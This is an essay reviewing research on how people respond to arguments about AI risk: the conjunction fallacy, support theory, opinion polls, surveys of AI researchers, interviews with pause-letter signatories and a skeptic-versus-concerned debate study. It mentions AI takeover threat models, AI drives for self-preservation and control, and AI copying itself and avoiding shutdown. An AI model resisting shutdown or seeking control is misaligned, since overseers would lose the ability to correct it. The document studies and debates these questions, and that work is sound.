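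The added detail has to connect with the rest. In another question, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the figure fell to 29%. From a set of problems about crimes and motives, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a cause tends to make an event seem likelier if the cause explains the event, seems fairly likely itself, and isn't something people would have thought of anyway.

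By that account, the extra steps in the takeover argument could win some listeners and lose others. Someone who already expects AGI may find human disempowerment more believable after hearing why companies would build dangerous systems and why ordinary testing would miss the danger. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy won't find the added cause likely, so it shouldn't help. Futurists who want an audience have a reason to keep adding details to their predictions, and *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay about the forecasters, asks readers how many their favorite futurist tacks onto each one.

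However, Tversky and Kahneman's participants were judging events, and nobody had given them premises to inspect. It is much easier to see where an argument could fail from a list of premises like Carlsmith's than from a story.

### Lists of possibilities

Naming routes to disaster that a description already covers shouldn't change its probability. In practice, naming them often raises people's estimates. To explain this, Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against an alternative A, is:

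s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

The support for a description is the evidence that comes to mind for it. Suppose a person estimates the chance of an event by its share of the total support. If "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 40 and "it doesn't" has 60, the person puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%. If we spell out several kinds of catastrophe and the support rises to 60, the estimate becomes 50%, although the event is the same. This is the unpacking effect. Spelling out the alternative instead lowers the estimate.

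Tversky, Koehler and two colleagues tested the effect on doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier et al., 1995). They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named three diagnoses the short list had left under "none of the above". Doctors with the short list put the chance of everything outside the first two diagnoses at 50%, while doctors with the long list put it at 69%.

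In another test, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in the hospital to living more than ten years. Only one outcome could happen, but the average estimates for the four added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students only two outcomes, survival and death in the hospital, the estimates added up to 99%. People were therefore giving too little weight to possibilities that the question left unnamed, rather than simply exaggerating whatever it asked about.

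The effect can extend to precautions. Medical students read a description of a woman with a fever and a headache, which noted that many diagnoses were possible. 20% wanted a brain scan when the note listed only sinusitis, compared with 32% when it also listed four conditions more serious than sinusitis.

Advocates of AI regulation can therefore probably raise concern by listing bioweapons, hacking and dirty bombs rather than saying "misuse". Soares's long list of things that could go wrong would raise estimates of ruin for the same reason, and a list of ways to survive would lower them. We can't tell from this which list gives the more accurate estimate, because a list can remind people of real dangers they had overlooked or make them dwell on remote ones.

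Later experiments found that naming an unlikely example can make people judge a claim less probable. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. The average estimate across their questions was 56%. It was about 57% when the question named a typical example, such as tarantulas, but fell to 45% when it named an unlikely one, such as horses, even though "horses or some other types of pets" covers the same animals as "some types of pets".

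This is the closest laboratory match to the landlord who throws away a tenant's whole letter because it mentions the wiring. A doubtful reader may likewise mark down a whole list of AI dangers because it includes swarms of tiny robots, when logically they should only ignore that item.

Detail can also weaken a case by making an event harder to think about. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which spelling out an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already bring the details to mind. The detail made the event seem less simple, and people took that as a sign that it was improbable. So a longer case may be more convincing if its details surprise people and make sense to them, but less convincing if people find the details odd or already know them.

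### Eleven short arguments about AI

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four quick polls that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024 on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate. One argument, a control, had the same introduction as the others, about AI threatening humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

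In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The sample's average estimate was 24% and its median was 11%.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control: humans whose own values are bad for the world, catastrophic tools, and the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as a new species or as capable agents with bad goals ranked lower. The argument from expert opinion ranked last. A commenter suggested that it lowered participants' estimates because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and many had started higher.

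That ranking is only weak support for the misuse argument, which the argument about catastrophic tools resembles more than the others do. With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each one. If an argument's true rate of raising estimates was 20%, chance could easily have produced an observed rate anywhere from 8% to 32%. The overall result is also shaky, because roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if each of them had been equally likely to go either way.

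Another reason for caution is that the control argument, which was about music, ranked third from the top on how compelling people found it, even though it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, as expected. A campaigner who asked people only which argument they found compelling might therefore choose one that ranks low at raising estimates. Every argument's average rating for how compelling it was fell between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Answers also depended on whether people used a slider, buttons or a text box.

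AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument in its first poll, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates went up on balance. The counterarguments are the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see them, so something else may have differed between the polls. An argument with many disputed premises might lose more support when counterarguments are shown, because opponents have more premises to answer, but the polls were too small to test that.

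### Messages and headlines

A larger test asked people to choose between messages instead of rating them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 messages about AI, three for each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method prevents people from giving everything a middling score, and each person saw each message about three times, so the results are much less noisy than those from AI Impacts.

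Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to the misuse argument, did modestly well. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Misuse ranked above extinction, as expected if arguments with fewer premises win wider assent, but the two most successful themes had nothing to do with mass harm.

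Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking by how close each danger is to people's lives. They also suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. None of these explanations involves the number of assumptions in an argument, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the explanations directly on AI messages.

Wording also affected the results. A single message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had three messages, so one unpersuasive message can change a theme's rank. A compelling message may also fail to produce action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely connected the risk to politics.

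For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines about AI destroying humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

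Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale. People still considered present harms more likely than existential ones, and the extinction headlines did not consistently make them worry less about present harms. In one experiment, people may have come to see those harms as less serious, but this effect did not appear in the next, larger experiment.

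These results count against the fear that talk of an AI takeover will weaken concern about more ordinary dangers. They don't fully answer the worry about the landlord, because he reads both claims in one letter from one person. Nobody in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments saw an advocate make a modest argument depend on a speculative one. The experiments also didn't include help with biological weapons among the present harms.

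### A long argument in a lecture hall

An audience at Harvard heard the takeover argument at much greater length on March 11, 2026, when Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

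The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies go largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose by 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
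|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for experts comes from two people who lowered their answers, so it could easily be chance.

The average rise was more than four times as large as in AI Impacts' main poll, even though the argument was longer and Kestin raised objections to it. One difference is that Soares could answer the objections. A commenter on the AI Impacts polls had similarly proposed following each counterargument with a reply. If Soares's replies explain the larger rise, a long argument that does badly in writing may still do well in a live discussion, where its defender can answer each doubt as it comes up.

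But the comparison is loose. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimates were far above those of the public in AI Impacts' polls. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares was evaluating his own persuasiveness. The event does show that a mostly sympathetic audience can be more convinced after a demanding argument, but not how a shorter case would have done with the same people.

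### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies varies the number of premises while keeping the subject and vividness the same. The closest is Lombrozo's *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), which measured an explanation's simplicity by how many causes it invoked and found that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, other things being equal. But the causes in an explanation are easier to count than the assumptions in an argument, and preferring an explanation is different from supporting a law.

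A better test is hard to design because adding a premise usually also adds words, images and a new topic. An experimenter could get around this with the phrase "whether or not". For example, every text could argue that outside testers should check whether new AI models can help with biological weapons. One text says the tests are necessary *because* AI will soon run laboratory equipment by itself. Another says they are necessary *whether or not* AI ever does so. Both texts mention the same machines at about the same length, but only the first text's argument depends on the prediction being true.

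The extra premises should also differ in popularity. That gives four texts, each with the same three core premises and three extra claims:

| Text | Extra claims | Does the argument need them? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Widely accepted | No |
| B | Widely accepted | Yes |
| C | Widely doubted | No |
| D | Widely doubted | Yes |

The experimenter would first ask a separate group how likely each claim is, to sort the accepted claims from the doubted ones. Other people would then each read one randomly chosen text and say whether they support the tests and how likely the tests are to prevent harm.

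If the number of premises alone puts people off, B will win clearly less support than A. If people mind only doubtful premises, A and B will win about the same support, and D will win less than C. If extra assumptions help by making a better story, B will win more support than A. Comparing A with C would test the landlord's reaction, since C mentions far-fetched claims without relying on them.

When Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of students still thought it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller. Readers told that an argument holds "whether or not" a claim is true may similarly skip over those words and treat the claim as part of the argument. The experimenter should therefore ask them afterward which claims the argument needed, and analyze the results both with and without those who answered wrongly.

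Each text should also have several versions about different dangers, so that one clumsy sentence can't determine the result. A text about music would be a useful control.

If about half of readers support the tests, the experimenter would need roughly 1,600 people per text, or about 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two texts. Checking whether doubtful premises reduce support by five points more than popular ones do would take about twice as many people, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

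A sample of the general public might include few people who have thought hard about AGI and rejected it. Since the claim is partly about them, the experimenter would have to recruit them separately, starting with people who work on AI.

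## Surveys of AI researchers

Nobody has run that experiment on people who work on AI, but several teams have surveyed them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Seven of the statements bear on the takeover argument:

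| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
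| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Many of the 77% who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks doubt the takeover argument. Since 42% of the experts agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. At least half of the experts agreed that researchers should be concerned but did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI, though some of them were neutral on that point.

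These answers are consistent because the popular statement doesn't specify what would cause a catastrophe, how likely one is, or what anyone should do beyond being concerned. One respondent thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Others can agree because they fear engineered viruses, autonomous weapons or a takeover. Safety researchers and people in industry differed by 2 points on whether the risks are overstated, but by only 1 point on whether researchers should be concerned.

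A hedged statement can still be unpopular. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, only 36% of whom agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The word "plausibly" weakens the claim, but agreeing still meant accepting that AI systems' decisions could be the cause and that the damage could be that severe.

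### Tool or agent

Field found that the experts' answers fell into two clusters. Experts who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will lack goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect that future systems will have drives for self-preservation and control, and to think researchers should be concerned.

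An expert who rejects one premise of the takeover argument is more likely to reject others, so multiplying together the shares that accept each premise makes the argument look less popular than it is. In the survey, 65% of the experts did not agree that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 63% did not agree that future AIs will be mere tools. If we treat each answer as a yes or no, about 41% of the experts would have withheld agreement from both statements if the answers were unrelated, and about 48% if the correlation were 0.3. The highest possible share is 63%. Field's map of the clusters leaves out correlations below 0.25. Unless the answers match almost perfectly, requiring a second premise still reduces support for the argument somewhat.

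The misuse argument has an extra advantage with the first cluster, because a controllable tool is also one that a terrorist can control.

About half of the experts expected AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is one premise of the takeover argument. Safety researchers' average agreement with this premise was only slightly higher than everyone else's. The two groups differed much more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the takeover argument is also mainly about whether people can keep control. However, the safety researchers' averages come from at most about ten people, and Field recruited most of them from a single fellowship program.

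Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Of all the experts surveyed, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. Worry about AI could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

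### Four readings

Field also tried to change the experts' minds by randomly giving each of them one of four readings:

- an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that focuses on other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of the near future
- a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

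The experts then rated the nine statements again. They had become slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and the four readings had similar effects. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible, which is the opposite of what we would expect if assuming less were enough to persuade them, although Russell's reputation may have helped.

The result is weak evidence either way. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the five-point scale. The experiment was also a poor test of the misuse argument. Field included the WIRED article as a baseline, and because it describes a way to block misuse, it may reassure readers as much as it alarms them.

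### One greatest worry

A team at University College London (UCL) let researchers describe their fears in their own words. For O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 4,260 researchers answered a survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, including these:

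| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Respondents named malicious use most often, about three times as often as existential risk. But the question ranks worries and doesn't measure belief. A researcher might accept every premise of the takeover argument, put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and still name misinformation because it is already happening.

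"Malicious use" is also much broader than the misuse argument. O'Donovan and colleagues define it as intentional use for harm by members of the public or criminals, and the respondent they quote as an example complains about armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations" as well as bad actors. "Misuse" covers incorrect or inappropriate use, which could include trusting a chatbot's medical advice. None of the categories is specifically about biological weapons or mass casualties.

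The ranking depends on how the team defined the categories. Worries related to a takeover fall under alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these make up at most 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use. The 10.4% is a maximum because the team put some answers in more than one category.

The format of the question mattered too. When the researchers picked harms from a list, cybercrime was among their top three. When they described their greatest worry in their own words, only 0.9% named fraud and 1.2% named security. Someone who can pick several harms may include cybercrime without ranking it first, and a list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of.

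Doubt about AGI explains only a little of why researchers rank existential risk so low. In the same survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who agreed, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

### Eleven scenarios

AI Impacts, which ran the polls on eleven short arguments, also surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About half of them rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, so they didn't have to choose among them.

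Grace and colleagues report that 73% of respondents thought AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. This scenario matches the misuse argument much more closely than UCL's "malicious use" does. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh for concern. The share giving it substantial or extreme concern was above 30% and at most 71%, the figure for economic inequality, which ranked fifth. A scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the role of humans in decisions ranked tenth.

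The misuse scenario won wider assent than either takeover scenario. But false information ranked first, at 86%, probably more because it is familiar than because it assumes little. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. A researcher who thinks a takeover is unlikely but catastrophic could give it the same rating as a likely, moderate harm.

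AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also presented the core of the takeover argument without any forecast about AGI. Respondents read Russell's summary of how a capable system may pursue a goal that differs from what people value and protect its own existence to achieve it. Of those asked, 86% thought this pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other AI problems. Part of the takeover argument can therefore win broad agreement by itself, though many who agree don't treat it as a priority.

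Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey also estimated the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question:

| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

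Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version can't describe a more probable event than the first. But its median estimate was twice as high. This resembles the error of the forecasters in Istanbul, who judged a diplomatic break more likely once the question supplied a cause. Naming the central idea of the takeover argument doesn't seem to have made the danger less believable to these researchers.

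### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction. They argue that the question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risks. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, defends their questions in the organization's October 2025 *FAQ*. She argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that researchers' guesses at least show that some people who work in AI are worried. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction.

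Grace also criticizes the UCL survey, which she says had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analyzed are about 4% of the people they invited. AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Both choices should have made the sample less skewed toward worried researchers.

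AI Impacts asked about eleven scenarios and used several versions of its main questions, which is a good answer to the charge that it allows only one framing. But the critics are right that the exact numbers deserve little trust, because they vary with the framing. In October 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

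The main results don't conflict. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about something likelier, and Grace agrees that AI researchers often express more concern about other issues. The 3% figure is the share of researchers who worry most about existential risk, so it doesn't show how many think it is a real possibility. The median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction doesn't show how few researchers consider it their main worry.

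### Surveys since 2024

In October 2025 Grace still described the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November, asked 241 language models the extinction question and compared their answers with those of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of risks. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks over the next five years, assuming that nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI. They gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents. Saeri and colleagues put harm that requires a person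 to use AI as a weapon in a separate category, which was also among the five most severe risks.

An expert who fears terrorists and an expert who fears an AI takeover can both give dangerous capabilities a high rating. The category works like a disjunctive argument, so its top ranking doesn't show which of the two arguments experts find more convincing.

The figures may also be too high. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 89%. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but people who rate 24 dangers one at a time may overestimate each one. The experts also saw one another's answers between rounds and could revise their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered independently.

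Researchers may be more willing to slow down AI development than they used to be. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of respondents to a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In October 2023, 35% of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the higher figure may not mean that researchers have changed their minds. Those who favor slowing down could also have different reasons, such as fear of misuse, of an AI takeover, or of losing their jobs.

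### Agreement and accuracy

A survey is better evidence than a list of signatures in that it also counts people who disagree. But most people invited don't respond, and the results depend heavily on who does. Even before the talk, the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave far higher estimates of a similar risk than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

To check whether worried researchers had inflated its survey results, AI Impacts looked at only the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence that the survey measured the field's opinion fairly, but it is also a reason to doubt that the 5% reflects much knowledge, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else.

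Experts can also be wrong about subjects closer to their own work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of the test's problems. If researchers generally underestimate progress like this, some of the 42% in Field's survey who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were probably too relaxed. But a mistake about programming scores is little evidence of whether powerful systems would seek power, or whether people could stop them.

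## Interviews and structured debates between skeptics and the concerned

People who answer surveys rarely get to explain their answers. Interviewers and debate organizers have let some of them do so, and the results show that supporting a policy can be only loosely linked to accepting the argument for it.

### What people agreed to when they signed the pause letter

The best-known request to slow AI down is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published on March 22, 2023. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

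In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate every job, whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. Someone who dismissed the last two questions could still sign because of the first two.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed AGI skeptics directly. It told readers who think AGI is hype, "That's OK", and gave them a version of the misuse argument. It said that malicious people can use today's systems, and that in 2022 researchers had shown that a model meant to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons. The argument didn't fit the policy well, because the pause would have left existing systems in use and done nothing about the misuse of GPT-4. It would have reduced later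 misuse only if companies had spent the six months building better safeguards.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed. The two MIT students emailed 143 people: the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 of them through personal conversations and the rest through written forms. Almost none of these people had signed with much hope of a pause, and most didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Some disagreed with far more than that:

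| Signatory | View of the letter or the pause | Reason for signing |
|---|---|---|
| Moshe Vardi, computer scientist | "Disagreed with almost every line" | Technology leaders were saying publicly that AI is too important to leave to the free market |
| Ricardo Baeza-Yates, computer scientist | Thought the request and the reasons were both wrong | It could have an impact on the public |
| Alessandro Perilli, technology executive | Neither expected nor hoped for a six-month pause | It would get attention from the media and regulators |
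| Joe Kwon, AI researcher | Would be happy with the side effects even if the pause failed | It would draw attention to risks and proposed rules |
| James Koppel, software researcher | Worries most about existential risk | He would do a lot to convince one person to take AI risks more seriously |

One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

The signatories' worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, the power of large companies, and the treatment of low-paid workers who label training data. Most mentioned job losses. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, was concerned about misuse, from scams to toxic substances that could kill large numbers of people. But the signatories didn't treat misuse as the reason they all shared.

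All the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none wanted to leave its development entirely to the free market. But they wanted very different things. Perilli didn't want OpenAI to stop its work, as long as outsiders could examine its data and training methods. Koppel thought that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Vardi was one of three people who suggested controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that wouldn't hold back research.

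Even an incompletely theorized agreement requires people to agree on a decision, and these signatories hadn't. They signed a precise request, but many of them treated it as a general protest about the speed of AI development. A signature on a specific text is better evidence of what the signer believes than one on a vague text only if people refuse to sign requests they disagree with, and Vardi and Baeza-Yates signed anyway. A reader who assumed that every signatory thought AI might wipe out humanity would have been wrong about most of this sample.

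The sample may not represent the other signatories. Only about a quarter of the people who were emailed contributed, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who simply agreed with the letter. The students had no way to learn about people who read the letter and refused to sign. They also gave few numbers. They wrote that "a large majority" didn't envision an apocalypse, while their short version in Communications of the ACM says only that many signatories were not primarily concerned about existential risk.

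The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September. Struckman and Kupiec had put the number above 50,000 a few months earlier. No pause had happened. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the letter to stop companies from working on more powerful models. The institute pointed instead to what governments had done since, such as hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. The popularity of ChatGPT would probably have led to some of that without the letter.

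### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI had to defend their reasons to people who rejected them, which the signatories never had to do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

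Half of the participants were "concerned". They were all specialists, whom the organizers found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The other half were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters and two of them specialists. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their median answers were:

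| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the debate | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

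The concerned group's estimated probability of catastrophe was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. The debate accounted for little of even that change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

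The skeptics were as sure as the concerned group that "powerful AI", defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100, so doubt about AGI doesn't explain the disagreement either. An argument that avoids assuming AGI would have dropped a premise these skeptics already accepted. They doubted later premises: that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to human extinction, that an advanced AI could easily kill everyone, and that society would respond badly.

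The definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap. It covered extinction, or a collapse that held the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost power to machines wouldn't count, although Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument treats that loss as very likely to be an existential catastrophe. One reader of the results made a similar complaint: he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

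### Steps and demonstrations

The collaboration also produced some of the most direct evidence that an argument's length matters to skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments help forecast the future.

The skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered a rapid extinction unlikely from the start. The concerned participants instead began with the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Someone who finds that comparison convincing needs few further steps to become worried. So the skeptics may have disliked the long arguments partly because of their starting point.

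The skeptics asked for evidence that a step in the argument was true. The organizers had both groups look for cruxes, questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, and years of AI progress without one would reassure the concerned group.

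Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from an average of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. To illustrate how much a good crux could change a skeptic's estimate, they describe a skeptic who starts at 1% and thinks a demonstration has a 20% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, he lowers his estimate to 0.4%. If it does, he raises it to about 3.4%, which is still far below the concerned group's 20%.

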